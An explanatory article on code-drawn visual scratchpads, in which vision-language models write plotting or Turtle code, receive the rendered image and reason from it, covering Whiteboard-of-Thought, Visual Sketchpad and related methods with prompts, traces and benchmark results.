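# Code-drawn visual scratchpads for multimodal language models

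## What a code-drawn scratchpad is

A code-drawn scratchpad lets an AI model answer a question with the help of a picture that it draws by writing code. A computer runs the code and returns the picture to the model, which then continues working towards an answer. Two research groups in the United States published the technique in June 2024. Their systems drew plots of mathematical functions, maps of routes described in words, extra lines on geometric figures, and boxes around objects in photographs.

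Code-drawn scratchpads are for vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. Many of these models output only text, but they can still draw by writing programs. Most of these systems use Python, whose libraries include Matplotlib, which plots charts and diagrams, and Turtle, which moves a pen across a canvas in response to simple commands. Vision-language models are trained on a great deal of such code and can write it without special preparation.

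*Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) contains about the smallest example of a code-drawn scratchpad, a puzzle that asks which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line running down from its right side. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, answered "b" when it worked in words alone. It named the right parts, a round bowl and a straight stem, but put them together the wrong way. In the drawn version, the model wrote a few lines of Turtle code to draw a circle with a radius of 50 units around the centre of the canvas, then a line from the circle's right edge, at (50, 0), down to (50, −100). The Python interpreter ran the code and produced a picture of a "q". The model then only had to recognise the letter, which is much easier than working out its orientation from a description.

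This example illustrates most of the subject's terms. The rendered image is the picture the interpreter produced. Re-reading is the step in which the model receives that image as new input and reasons from it. The trace is the full record of the run, including its text, code, rendered images and answer. The passage about bowls and stems is a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Menon and colleagues describe the common version of this method, in which a user adds an instruction to think step by step, the model writes its reasoning, and the model then receives that reasoning with a request for the answer. Their own method follows the same order but replaces the written reasoning with a picture.

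A tool call is a command that names a tool and supplies its arguments; a separate program runs the command and returns text or an image for the model to use in its next step, as described in the survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025). In a code-drawn scratchpad, the tool is the code interpreter and the argument is an entire program. The model can therefore request any figure it can program, whereas a fixed set of tools would limit it to the operations those tools provide.

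The survey also gives a compact formal statement of what changes. In ordinary use a vision-language model encodes the image once, into a fixed set of features *v*, and then produces its reasoning word by word. Each word *xₜ* comes from a probability distribution

P(*xₜ* | *x₁* … *xₜ₋₁*, *v*, *Q*),

where *Q* is the question. The text grows and *v* stays as it was. When pictures can serve as steps in the reasoning, the distribution becomes

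P(*zₜ* | *Sₜ*, *I*, *Q*),

where *I* is the original image, *Sₜ* is the history of all earlier steps, and each step *zₜ* can be either text or a picture. With a code-drawn scratchpad the picture enters the history by a detour: the model produces a program, and the interpreter turns the program into the image.

Drawing a figure with code also records its structure in text. *HistGramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models redraw historical mathematical diagrams, uses TikZ, a language for drawing figures in LaTeX documents. A TikZ program names each point, then lists the lines and labels to draw. A reader can find in the code that the line through A and B meets the circle at C, whereas a scan of the same figure contains that fact only as an arrangement of dark pixels. *HistGramBench* also cautions that a program can compile and still draw the wrong figure, which applies to all drawing by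 code.

### The lineage up to June 2024

The term "scratchpad" comes from a text-only method. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so a long calculation may not fit into a single step. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the intermediate steps before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model writes the problem with a carry of 0, then the digit 6 with a carry of 1, then the digit 8 with a carry of 0, and finally the sum, 86. Nye and colleagues expected this to let the model spend more steps on a harder problem and refer back to earlier results instead of holding them in its internal activations. They also expected that writing each result as definite symbols would keep small errors from building up. A person can also read the scratchpad to find where a sum went wrong, which the researchers found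 useful in their own work.

They applied the same idea to computer programs. The model had to write out, line by line, which instruction a Python program would carry out next and what value each variable would then have. They called this record the program's "trace", a narrower use of the word than the one above. The model was predicting the program's behaviour and could get it wrong. With a code-drawn scratchpad, a real interpreter runs the code, so the picture follows from the code exactly, even if the code itself is wrong.

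The difference between a scratchpad and a chain of thought is partly one of emphasis, since both are text that comes before an answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes them by how intermediate results persist. In a chain of thought, values appear one after another in the text, while a scratchpad is a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse. A scratchpad also leaves more for an outsider to check, but the survey notes that nothing in it verifies that one state follows correctly from the one before. A drawn scratchpad has the same weakness, because the model can translate a problem into the wrong figure or misread a correct one.

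A different line of work brought in images by having language models write programs that called specialist vision models, each of which does one visual task, such as detecting objects or estimating how far away things are. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presented VisProg, a system that gave the language model GPT-3 sample instructions with matching programs, then a new instruction. GPT-3 wrote a program for the new instruction from a set of 20 modules. For example, to answer whether a small truck is to the left or right of the people wearing helmets, the program locates those people, crops the part of the image to one side of them, and has a question-answering module check that part for a small truck. GPT-3 wrote the program without access to the image.

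VisProg did produce pictures as it ran. Each module could summarise its inputs and outputs, including crops and boxes, and the interpreter joined the summaries into what Gupta and Kembhavi called a "visual rationale". This was meant for the human user, who could inspect it for mistakes and reword the instruction, and it was never passed to GPT-3.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) followed a few months later and used unrestricted Python instead of VisProg's own small language. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of children and muffins and the question of how many muffins each child can have for the division to be fair. The generated program finds and counts the muffins and the children, then divides eight muffins by two children to get four each. Python supplies the arithmetic, along with loops and conditions where a question needs them. But the model writes the whole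 program before any of it runs. If the detector had found only seven muffins, the program would have rounded down and returned three, and the model would have had no chance to look at the detector's boxes and notice the missing muffin.

Set-of-Mark prompting changes the image and leaves the text of the question as it was. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wanted GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, to refer to exact places in a photograph, which it did poorly when it had to give coordinates. They used segmentation models to divide the image into regions and laid a number over each one. GPT-4V could then identify the laptop on the right as "9" and the lamp as "12". Marks added on top of an existing image, such as boxes, masks, labels or lines, are called an overlay. Yang and colleagues considered it important that the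 marks be "speakable", so that the model could use them in its own sentences. The overlay was finished before GPT-4V received anything, so the model could not choose what to mark.

By the end of 2023, language models were writing programs that processed images, and vision-language models were using marks that other software had drawn. The two papers of June 2024 combined these approaches by showing the model a picture that its own code had drawn. In *Visual Sketchpad*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2024) worked with questions that mostly came with an image, and let the model combine plotting libraries with specialist vision models. In one of their geometry problems, the model has to find an angle and draws an auxiliary line, a line added to a figure to make some relation usable. It draws the line parallel to an existing one, so that the rules for parallel lines apply to the angle. To decide whether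 any cookies in a photograph lie on top of others, the model calls for a depth map, a picture that shows distance as colour. Menon and Vondrick, who had both worked on ViperGPT, worked with Richard Zemel on questions posed purely in text, and used only standard drawing libraries.

Both groups preferred code to models that generate images from a description. Hu and colleagues argued that lines, boxes and marks are closer to the way people sketch and better for reasoning. Menon and colleagues objected that image generators of the time could make varied and attractive pictures but could not easily produce an exact figure.

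According to Hu and colleagues, the new feature is that the model can change its plan after it receives its own drawing, whereas VisProg and ViperGPT fixed the plan in advance. If an object detector puts a box in the wrong place, the model in Visual Sketchpad receives an image with the misplaced box and can take another route. Hu and colleagues say it can do so "in principle", but the model may not notice the error. Both Visual Sketchpad and whiteboard-of-thought return the picture to the model, but the claim fits Visual Sketchpad better because it was built for repeated rounds of drawing. The whiteboard-of-thought experiments generally went from one picture to an answer, and its inventors left having models revise their own drawings to later work.

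### Neighbouring techniques

The term "thinking with images" covers more than code-drawn scratchpads. Su and colleagues divide the field by how much of each visual operation the model devises itself. They place Set-of-Mark among methods that rely on a fixed set of tools, and they group VisProg, ViperGPT and Visual Sketchpad together because in each the model composes the operations in code. For someone judging an answer, it matters at least as much whether the picture is returned to the model, which happens in Visual Sketchpad but not in VisProg or ViperGPT.

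Three other techniques are easy to confuse with drawing by code. Cropping and zooming give the model a closer view of existing pixels but add no marks. Image-generation models produce pixels directly, without a program that a person could read or run again. Some text-only models draw, for instance by arranging keyboard characters into a grid, but never receive the result as an image. Working systems mix these techniques freely. Visual Sketchpad, for example, includes a cropping function.

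### Two questions

Drawing may improve a model's answers for the same reason it helps people, who add lines to geometry problems and sketch maps because some relations are easier to see than to deduce. Su and colleagues expect that once an auxiliary line is in the figure, a model can recognise a right angle or a pair of congruent triangles instead of having to deduce it. But when the question consists of text and the model writes all the drawing code, the rendered image contains nothing that the code had not already determined. The image can then help only if the model reads the relation more reliably from an image than from words or code. When a specialist vision model contributes boxes or a depth map, it adds outside information, so some of the credit for a better answer may belong to the specialist.

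The other question is whether the drawing shows how the model reached its answer. Su and colleagues describe generated code as a transparent record of reasoning that people can inspect and correct. Surís and colleagues make the stronger claim that their approach, ViperGPT, guarantees faithfulness by construction. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace shows what actually produced the answer, rather than giving a plausible account of it. The claim has some merit, at least down to the level of individual modules, because ViperGPT's answer is whatever the program returns. A code-drawn scratchpad lacks that guarantee because its program returns a picture, and the model can re-read the picture without basing its answer on it. The model could draw a correct auxiliary line and then calculate its answer without using the line, and the trace might look the same as if the line had been used.

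## How the drawing loop works, step by step

In whiteboard-of-thought the model draws and re-reads once per question. In Visual Sketchpad it repeats the cycle until it decides that it can answer.

### Whiteboard-of-thought

Whiteboard-of-thought makes two requests to the model and runs the Python interpreter between them. The first request contains the question and a system prompt, which gives instructions that apply to the whole exchange. Menon and colleagues used it to tell GPT-4o that it writes Matplotlib or Turtle code, and that the user will run the code and return the results as images. They added, "Do NOT produce a final answer to the query until considering the visualization." Without this sentence, GPT-4o often answered immediately, in many cases as if it had already received an image. The prompt is "zero-shot", meaning it contains no worked examples.

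GPT-4o usually replied with some explanation and a block of code. A regular expression (a text search pattern) extracted the code, and the interpreter ran it. The pattern would miss any code outside a marked block. The second request sent the picture back and asked for the answer. Menon and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, for the code but only 256 for the answer. Both requests used a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token.

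In the experiments, GPT-4o needed more guidance than this. For words or digits built out of keyboard characters, the prompt also reminded the model to include every character and warned that rows can differ in length. For routes described in words, the prompt defined which way was up, set each step to 200 Turtle units and asked for a red dot at the final position. OpenAI's content filter also flagged many of the pictures as inappropriate, especially pixelated ones that reached the edges, until Menon and colleagues resized them and added a white border. These changes don't reveal the answers, but someone who uses only the core instruction may get more failures than the published results suggest.

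### The "q" puzzle in coordinates

The puzzle from the first section is to identify the lowercase letter that is "a circle with a vertical line touching it to the right going down". GPT-4o's Turtle code consists essentially of four pen movements.

| Command | Pen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `goto(0, -50)` | up | moves to where the bottom of the circle will be |
| `circle(50)` | down | draws a circle of radius 50 |
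| `goto(50, 0)` | up | moves to the circle's rightmost point |
| `goto(50, -100)` | down | draws the vertical line |

Turtle's pen starts facing right, and the `circle` command places the centre one radius to the pen's left. When the pen faces right, its left is up, so a circle of radius 50 started at (0, −50) has its centre at (0, 0) and runs from −50 to 50 on both axes. The line *x* = 50 touches the circle only at (50, 0). From there it continues down to (50, −100), which is 50 units below the bottom of the circle.

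The letters "b", "d", "p" and "q" all consist of a round part and a straight part. In this figure, the line is on the right, which fits only "d" and "q", and it goes below the circle, which rules out "d", so the figure is a "q". However, the line starts halfway up the circle instead of at the top, so the picture could also be read as a 9. This ambiguity is a good reason to repeat the question, which mentions a lowercase letter, when the picture goes back to the model.

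Answering in words, GPT-4o correctly repeated that the line was on the right and extended downward, but then gave the wrong answer, "b". With some randomness in its output, it picked haphazardly among the four letters. When it draws the letter, it only has to turn "right" into a positive *x* and "down" into a falling *y* before it reads the picture.

### Visual Sketchpad

Hu and colleagues divide each round into a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is a short plan in words, such as drawing a line parallel to an existing one. The action is a block of Python that carries out the plan. The observation is whatever comes back when the code runs, usually a picture and sometimes printed text. All of it joins the context, the material that the model receives at the next step:

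*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *p*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁).

Here *c*ₜ is the context at step *t*, *p*ₜ is the plan, *a*ₜ is the action, and *o*ₜ₊₁ is the observation that the action produces. The context starts as the question with its image, and this rule only adds to it. After two rounds it is (*c*₀, *p*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *p*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂), so the model has both earlier pictures and both blocks of code when it makes its third plan. The loop ends when the model writes an answer followed by the word TERMINATE.

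For questions about photographs, the prompt describes a set of Python functions, several of which call specialist vision models. Each description gives the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a docstring, a plain-language note on what it does and returns. The model never receives the function's code. The docstrings also include a lot of practical advice. For example, the object detector's docstring says that the detector can miss objects or box the wrong ones, so its output should be treated only as a reference. The prompt also tells the model to use the tools for locating things by coordinates and answering questions about small details, because it is poor at both.

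A function named `display` places an image in the next observation. If the code creates an image without calling `display`, such as a crop to pass to another tool, the image stays out of the context.

Hu and colleagues print the full log of a run on whether a red balloon is above or below a white one. GPT-4o first calls the detector with the phrases "red balloon" and "white balloon" and displays the result. The observation is the message "Execution success" and the photograph, with no boxes on the balloons. GPT-4o writes that the detector did not mark them and that it will try a sliding-window search, which is recommended in one of the docstrings for small objects. This tool moves a window a third of the size of the image across the photograph in steps of two-ninths, which gives four positions in each direction, or 16 windows. It returns the windows in which the detector finds something.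 GPT-4o identifies both balloons in the fourth and fifth returned windows, answers that the red one is below, and ends the run.

For mathematical questions, Hu and colleagues replace the vision tools with sample plotting code. Their prompt for deciding whether a function is even, odd or neither makes drawing optional: "You can generate matplotlib code to visualize the function." They also instruct the model to give the classification first, which is nearly the opposite of Menon and colleagues' instruction to hold the answer back. Because the model can answer without drawing, anyone evaluating the system has to check the trace to see whether it drew anything.

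The code that Hu and colleagues released uses AutoGen, a framework for building programs around conversations with language models, and runs the model's Python in a Jupyter session. Each specialist vision model has its own server, so the loop can run on an ordinary computer while the specialists use a machine with graphics processors. The program saves the trace, the answer and a usage summary for each question. The documented setup disables AutoGen's use of Docker, a tool that isolates programs from the rest of a computer. This is convenient for research, but anyone who accepts questions from strangers should restore some form of isolation, because the model can write any Python code.

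### One drawing or several

*Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the main argument for repeated rounds, which is that a model cannot check a prediction or recover from a mistake in a single turn.

The measured benefit of extra rounds is less clear. *SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of drawing strokes on an image. The model either produced all its strokes and its answer in a single reply, or drew one stroke per turn and received the image with all earlier strokes on it. The single reply was about as accurate or better, and the stroke-by-stroke version took almost six times as many turns. On a test of which container a dropped ball will land in, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96% with a single reply and 80% stroke by stroke. On checking a path through a maze, GPT-5 fell from 92.8% with a single reply to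 82.1% stroke by stroke, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98%. But the models could not undo or edit a stroke, so the experiment does not test whether a second attempt can repair a bad picture.

The model normally reviews its own drawings in a code-drawn scratchpad, so repair also depends on how well it judges them. *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark in which models edit programs that build 3D objects, found that a model does better when it receives renders of its result. Detailed comments from a reviewer helped more, raising the score of GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, from 64.7% to 85.6%. A system that rendered its own result and decided when to stop scored lower than that.

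A better prompt can prevent some problems that would otherwise need another round. Menon and colleagues found that their route maps were often correct but illegible, because the words "Final Position" overlapped the name of the object there. Returning each map to GPT-4o for correction would have worked, but they considered it too costly, and they fixed the problem by telling the model to use a red dot without text. One drawing is a sensible default when the question fully specifies the figure. Several rounds are worthwhile when a tool may fail, as the balloon detector did, or when the model cannot choose the next operation until it has the result of the last one.

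### Blank canvas or input image

If the question is only text, the model starts with a blank canvas. If it includes an image, the builder can have the model redraw the image from scratch or draw on top of it. Drawing on top keeps the original pixels, so the model can't lose or distort part of the image by copying it badly, but it has to put the marks in the right place. Visual Sketchpad leaves much of this placement to specialist vision models, which return boxes with coordinates. Its detector and segmentation tools also keep the original image alongside the annotated one, in case the marks cover something.

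Geometry is a special case because Hu and colleagues give the model both the diagram and the Matplotlib code that draws it. The model adds auxiliary lines by editing that code, so a new line can start exactly at a named point. A user who photographs a textbook page has no such code, so the system would first have to reconstruct it.

If the model places its own marks, a coordinate grid along the edges of the image may help it place them accurately. Collins and colleagues asked models to connect numbered dots and measured how far their lines were from the true positions. The grid cut GPT-5's median error from 110.5 to 40.1 pixels but raised Gemini 3 Pro's error from 4.6 to 33.2 pixels, perhaps because the grid was coarser than Gemini's own position estimates. Collins and colleagues therefore treat the grid as a setting to choose for each model.

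### Worked examples in the prompt

Whiteboard-of-thought's prompt contains no worked examples. Hu and colleagues wrote the functions in Visual Sketchpad's vision prompt themselves, so a model cannot have learned how to combine them, as it could with those in Matplotlib and Turtle. The prompt includes six worked examples as well as the docstrings. These examples take up space in every request, even when they don't resemble the question, and may steer the model towards the solutions they show.

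*PyVision* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model no functions for detection or segmentation, only Python with standard libraries for images and numerical work, and the model writes whatever tools it needs. The prompt is mostly a set of conventions. The input image is already loaded under a fixed variable name, and the prompt includes its resolution so that the model can crop it accurately. The model's code returns text through `print` and images through `plt.show()`, Matplotlib's command for displaying a figure. Separate tags mark code and final answers. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely wrote code that crashed under these conventions.

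### Whether the code stays beside the picture

Menon and colleagues tried the second request both with the earlier exchange, including the code, and with the image alone. The results differed by no more than one percentage point, so they generally sent only the image, which used far fewer tokens. They also note that an answer based on the image alone must be faithful to the image, whereas a model that is also given the code could take its answer from the code. They kept the earlier exchange for their illustrative examples.

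Visual Sketchpad always keeps the code, because its context rule keeps every action. This helps a model that draws repeatedly, since the code records exactly where the existing lines are. When Collins and colleagues removed the text record of earlier strokes from their stroke-by-stroke version, leaving only the image with the strokes on it, the drawings became noticeably worse. This result is compatible with that of Menon and colleagues, who asked the model to read a finished picture, because continuing an unfinished one takes more precise knowledge of positions. A builder could keep the code while the model is drawing and remove it for the final reading.

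### When the code fails

Whiteboard-of-thought has no repair step. If the code raises an error, it produces no picture, and Menon and colleagues mark the question as wrong. They reduced the number of such cases with the reminders in the prompt.

If the code fails, a loop can return the error message and let the model try again. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write programs for the 3D software Blender, includes a template for the retry message. It contains the original task, the failed code, a status line and the error output. The error output is cut to 3,000 characters, with 70% from the beginning and 30% from the end. The template also includes a list of common causes, such as a wrong argument name or a missing import, and an instruction to write a complete corrected script. Each retry is a new request without the earlier conversation. This keeps the request short, but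 the model can repeat a mistake from two attempts ago because it has no record of it.

Zhao and colleagues run each block of code in a separate process so that a crash does not end the session or destroy earlier work. They also preserve variables between rounds, so the model can crop an image in one round and measure something in the crop in the next. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific questions about images, likewise uses a single Jupyter session for all the rounds of a question. The drawback is that reproducing a picture from the trace requires running all the blocks again in order, because a late block may rely on a variable from an early one.

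Error messages catch only some failures. In the balloon run, the first block of code ran without errors but returned a useless picture under the heading "Execution success".

### Limits on the number of turns

In Visual Sketchpad, the model ends the loop by writing TERMINATE. A working system also needs a limit on the number of turns, since a model may keep trying variations on a drawing that will never help. *S1-VL* allows at most eight turns with images. *DrawingBench* (2025), which tests drawing through mouse actions, allows only two attempts, because pilot tests showed a gain of about 1% after the second. However, its models receive a score and a list of errors between attempts, which a scratchpad cannot provide for a new question.

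*PyVision-RL* (2026) trained models to use a similar loop without a tight limit on turns. Its video model solved most questions on one benchmark in three turns and some in nine. A large share of its image model's code replotted the original picture unchanged, which the researchers interpret as the model taking another look. If so, the replotting may be useful, but a count of turns or images will overstate how much a model draws.

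### Running cost

Hu and colleagues report the average number of tokens per question for 11 tasks, and what those tokens cost with GPT-4o in 2024.

| Task | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Is a function convex or concave? | 2,211 | $0.011 |
| Are two points in a graph connected? | 2,819 | $0.014 |
| Is a function even, odd or neither? | 2,994 | $0.015 |
| Do two graphs have the same structure? | 3,143 | $0.016 |
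| Matching parts of similar objects across photographs | 11,508 | $0.058 |
| Questions designed to expose visual weaknesses (MMVP) | 11,870 | $0.059 |
| Spatial relations | 12,848 | $0.064 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 13,206 | $0.066 |
| Relative depth | 14,078 | $0.070 |
| Matching the same point across photographs | 16,988 | $0.085 |
| Finding small objects (V*Bench) | 26,647 | $0.133 |

Every task with photographs uses more than three times as many tokens as any mathematical task. Hu and colleagues do not break the totals down, but the vision prompt includes the tool descriptions and six examples before the question, and each displayed image adds more tokens. V*Bench, the source of the balloon question, uses the most tokens, about 12 times as many as the convexity task. A sliding-window search can return up to 16 images at once, and they all stay in the context until the run ends.

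The dollar figures come to about $5 per million tokens on every task, so they will not apply to a model with different prices. The token counts are a more useful guide. Hu and colleagues give no figures for geometry, maximum flow or chess. They also give none for GPT-4o answering the same questions without the drawing tool, so the table does not show how much drawing adds to the cost. The table also leaves out the servers for the specialist vision models, which a builder has to pay for separately.

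## Drawing for text puzzles, mathematics and graphs

In 2024, Menon and colleagues measured how much drawing helped GPT-4o with puzzles and routes described in text. Hu and colleagues did the same for mathematical problems with GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo. There seems to be no published rerun of either set of tests on a model from 2025 or 2026, so a builder can't use the scores to estimate how much a current model would gain. They still help show which questions suit a drawing, partly because drawing made some answers worse.

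### Pictures made of keyboard characters

ASCII art arranges keyboard characters into a picture. A person sees the picture immediately, but a language model receives the characters as a single sequence, row by row, so two characters that touch vertically can be far apart in its input. Menon and colleagues compare this to hearing someone read ASCII art aloud.

A suitable drawing is a grid of coloured cells. In one of the paper's sample programs, GPT-4o counts the rows, finds the longest one and fills a cell for each character, with white for a full stop, grey for a slash and black for an asterisk. The grid keeps the pattern but removes the distracting shapes of the characters.

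The tests came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. One task used handwritten digits converted to characters, another used English words in decorative lettering, and a third asked for the pronunciation of kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. Menon and colleagues randomly sampled 250 examples from each task, checked them by hand, and removed any multiple-choice options.

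| Task | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Whiteboard-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19.6% | 21.6% | 66.0% |
| Words | 24.8% | 27.2% | 66.4% |
| Kanji | 1.1% | 1.1% | 73.8% |

The kanji percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 250, so that set was probably smaller. In all three tasks, chain of thought gave GPT-4o almost no improvement, while drawing raised its accuracy at least 39 points above chain of thought. Menon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors on the digits to the model misreading the picture.

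The word task mixes five styles of lettering, and the results differ greatly between them.

| Style | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Whiteboard-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | 0% | 0% | 92.1% |
| Basic | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| Doh | 50.0% | 62.5% | 89.6% |
| Bubble | 100% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Dot Matrix | 0% | 0% | 11.8% |

The paper's abstract mentions accuracy of "up to 92%" in settings where chain of thought scores 0%, but this figure is for the 3D style alone. On Dot Matrix lettering, drawing raised the score from 0% to only 11.8%.

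Bubble lettering contains the word in ordinary letters, surrounded by extra characters. In Doh lettering, each large letter is made of copies of itself, so a large A is a pattern of As. A model can read both styles without recognising any shapes, and all the words that GPT-4o got right without drawing were in these two styles. Drawing Bubble text turned readable letters into a picture, so GPT-4o could now make a mistake either in drawing the text or in recognising the result.

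The published percentages imply that about 38 of the 250 words were in Bubble style, and that GPT-4o got all of them right from the text but only 16 from its drawings. A system that read the Bubble words as text and drew the rest would have scored about 75% overall, compared with 66.4% for drawing everything. It would need to recognise Bubble lettering, which should be easy because the word's letters appear in order.

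Menon and colleagues also tried rendering the characters as an image in ordinary type, without asking GPT-4o to design a drawing. GPT-4o then scored only 22.0% on the word task, slightly below its score when answering from the text. It seemed to confuse the large shapes with the small characters that made them up. It also gave many answers related to technology, such as "hello world", perhaps because ASCII art often appears beside such phrases on the internet. Skipping the design step may therefore remove the whole benefit of using an image.

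The benchmark *ASCIIBench* (2025) found that models classified ASCII art best when they received only an image of it. They did worse with the text alone or with both text and image. This supports sending back only the picture, as whiteboard-of-thought does, at least for questions about shape.

A calligram, a poem whose words form a picture, presents a similar problem. Menon and colleagues gave GPT-4o an English translation of a Guillaume Apollinaire poem, arranged in the shape of the Eiffel Tower. Working in text, it identified the shape as a tongue or speech bubble, probably because the poem contains the word "tongue". After drawing the poem, it recognised the tower. But when given the French original, GPT-4o named the Eiffel Tower whatever shape the words made, because it had memorised the poem. A drawing system's correct answer on a famous example may therefore come from memory.

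### Routes described in words

For a route, the model can draw a map, label the object at each stop and mark the end. When it re-reads the map, it only has to find the label beside the mark. Menon and colleagues used questions that Yutaro Yamada and colleagues had written to test spatial understanding, with 100 for each of five layouts.

| Layout | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Whiteboard-of-thought |
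|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 14% | 25% | 41% |
| Hexagon | 3% | 8% | 61% |
| Triangle | 16% | 26% | 55% |
| Square grid | 68% | 98% | 50% |
| Rhombus (a square grid turned by 45 degrees) | 63% | 51% | 52% |
| Average | 33% | 42% | 52% |

A likely reason for the difference between squares and hexagons is that position is harder to track on a hexagonal layout without drawing. On a square grid, each step changes one coordinate by a whole number, so a model can track its position with two integers. On a hexagonal layout, a step of 200 units at 60 degrees to the horizontal moves 100 units across and about 173 up. The model has to carry these awkward numbers through every turn, whereas Turtle calculates the position from the angle and distance. Yamada and colleagues also suggested that models have more practice with square grids, because tables, city blocks and maze-programming problems are common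 on the internet.

With chain of thought, GPT-4o made only two mistakes in 100 questions on square grids, so drawing could hardly improve on this. Drawing also meant that the model could write the wrong code or misread the map. The scores with drawing all lie between 41% and 61%, which suggests that these errors limited accuracy on every layout. Drawing raised accuracy on hexagons from 8% to 61% but lowered it on squares from 98% to 50%. A system that used chain of thought for square grids and maps for everything else would have averaged 61%.

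Menon and colleagues write that drawing improved performance on every layout except the square grid. That claim is hard to defend for the rhombus, where drawing scored one point higher than chain of thought and 11 points lower than direct answering. With 100 questions per layout, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so a one-point difference is too small to show an improvement.

Maps are one example of drawing the visual result of a series of actions described in text. Menon and colleagues suggest using a log of players' actions in a video game to draw what they have built and check whether it is suitable for children. They give one example and do not measure accuracy.

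### Visual Sketchpad's mathematics scores

Hu and colleagues tested their system on geometry problems from the Geometry3K dataset and on six tasks from IsoBench, a benchmark that presents each problem in several forms, such as text and images. The models received the IsoBench problems as text.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with drawing | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
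| Geometry | not listed | 62.5% | 66.7% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| Maximum flow | 128 | 25.0% | 66.3% | 32.8% | 96.8% |
| Graph isomorphism | 128 | 50.8% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 97.6% |
| Graph connectivity | 128 | 96.1% | 98.4% | 66.0% | 97.6% |
| Convexity | 255 | 87.2% | 94.9% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| Parity | 383 | 84.4% | 94.7% | 80.5% | 71.5% |
| Chess winner | 257 | 61.1% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 64.2% |

The paper gives two averages for GPT-4o's improvement, 12.7% in the abstract and 11.2% in the main text. The seven differences in the table average about 12.0 percentage points. For GPT-4 Turbo, the average is 23.4 in both the text and the table. GPT-4o's average depends heavily on maximum flow, which improved by 41.3 points. Without that task, the average is about 7 points.

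Other statements in the paper also conflict with the table. The text claims an improvement on every task, but GPT-4 Turbo fell 9.0 points on parity. The text also gives GPT-4 Turbo more than 90% on convexity and parity, where the table has 77.3% and 71.5%. The table's caption claims that the system outperforms all baselines, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, working only from text, scored 74.4% on chess, about 10 points more than either model with a drawn board. Some of the graph scores, including 66.3% and 65.3%, do not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 128, so a few questions may be missing. The table is a better source to cite than the prose, but small differences in it should be treated with caution.

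### Plots of functions

A function is even if *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*, and odd if *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*). On a plot, the left half of an even function is a mirror image of the right half, while an odd function looks the same after half a turn about the origin. Hu and colleagues print a prompt with this example:

*f*(*x*) = −2*x*⁵ / (2*x*⁸ − 4*x*⁶ + 12*x*⁴ + 4*x*² + 11.16).

The denominator has only even powers of *x*, so replacing *x* with −*x* leaves it unchanged. The replacement reverses the sign of the numerator, so the function is odd. Its value is about −0.08 at *x* = 1 and about 0.08 at *x* = −1, and a plot shows the same change of sign along the whole curve.

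Hu and colleagues acknowledge that algebra is the proper method here for a person. They plotted the functions because the models made mistakes working out *f*(−*x*) or a derivative. But a plot cannot always answer the question. Adding 0.001 to this function would make it neither even nor odd, but would move the curve by less than 1% of its greatest height, which neither a person nor a model is likely to notice.

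This weakness might have contributed to GPT-4 Turbo's loss on parity. The loss is about 34 of the 383 questions, too large to dismiss as chance, and Hu and colleagues do not explain it. GPT-4o gained 10.3 points on the same questions, so the problem was not with plotting in general.

Convexity suits a plot better, because it concerns the overall shape of the curve. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. The example in the prompt is *f*(*x*) = 7.57 − 0.08|*x*|, which is concave because its graph is an upside-down V. Between *x* = −10 and *x* = 10, the function ranges only from 6.77 to 7.57, so the V would look almost flat if the vertical axis started at zero. Matplotlib fits the axis to the data by default, which makes the peak obvious.

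### Graphs as networks

Here, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of them joined by edges. Hu and colleagues gave the models each graph as an adjacency matrix, a table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* shows whether an edge joins node *i* to node *j*. The models could draw the graph with the Python library NetworkX.

In the connectivity task, the model must decide whether a path exists between two nodes. In one prompt, the nodes are 4 and 0 in a nine-node graph numbered from 0. To answer from the matrix, the model has to look up row 4 to find node 2, then row 2 to find node 1, and so on until it has the path 4–2–1–6–5–0. If it misreads one of these rows, it loses the path. In a drawing, the path is a visible line, and nodes 3 and 7 are separate because they have no edges. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 66.0% to 97.6% on this task. GPT-4o was already at 96.1%, and its gain of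 2.3 points equals three questions.

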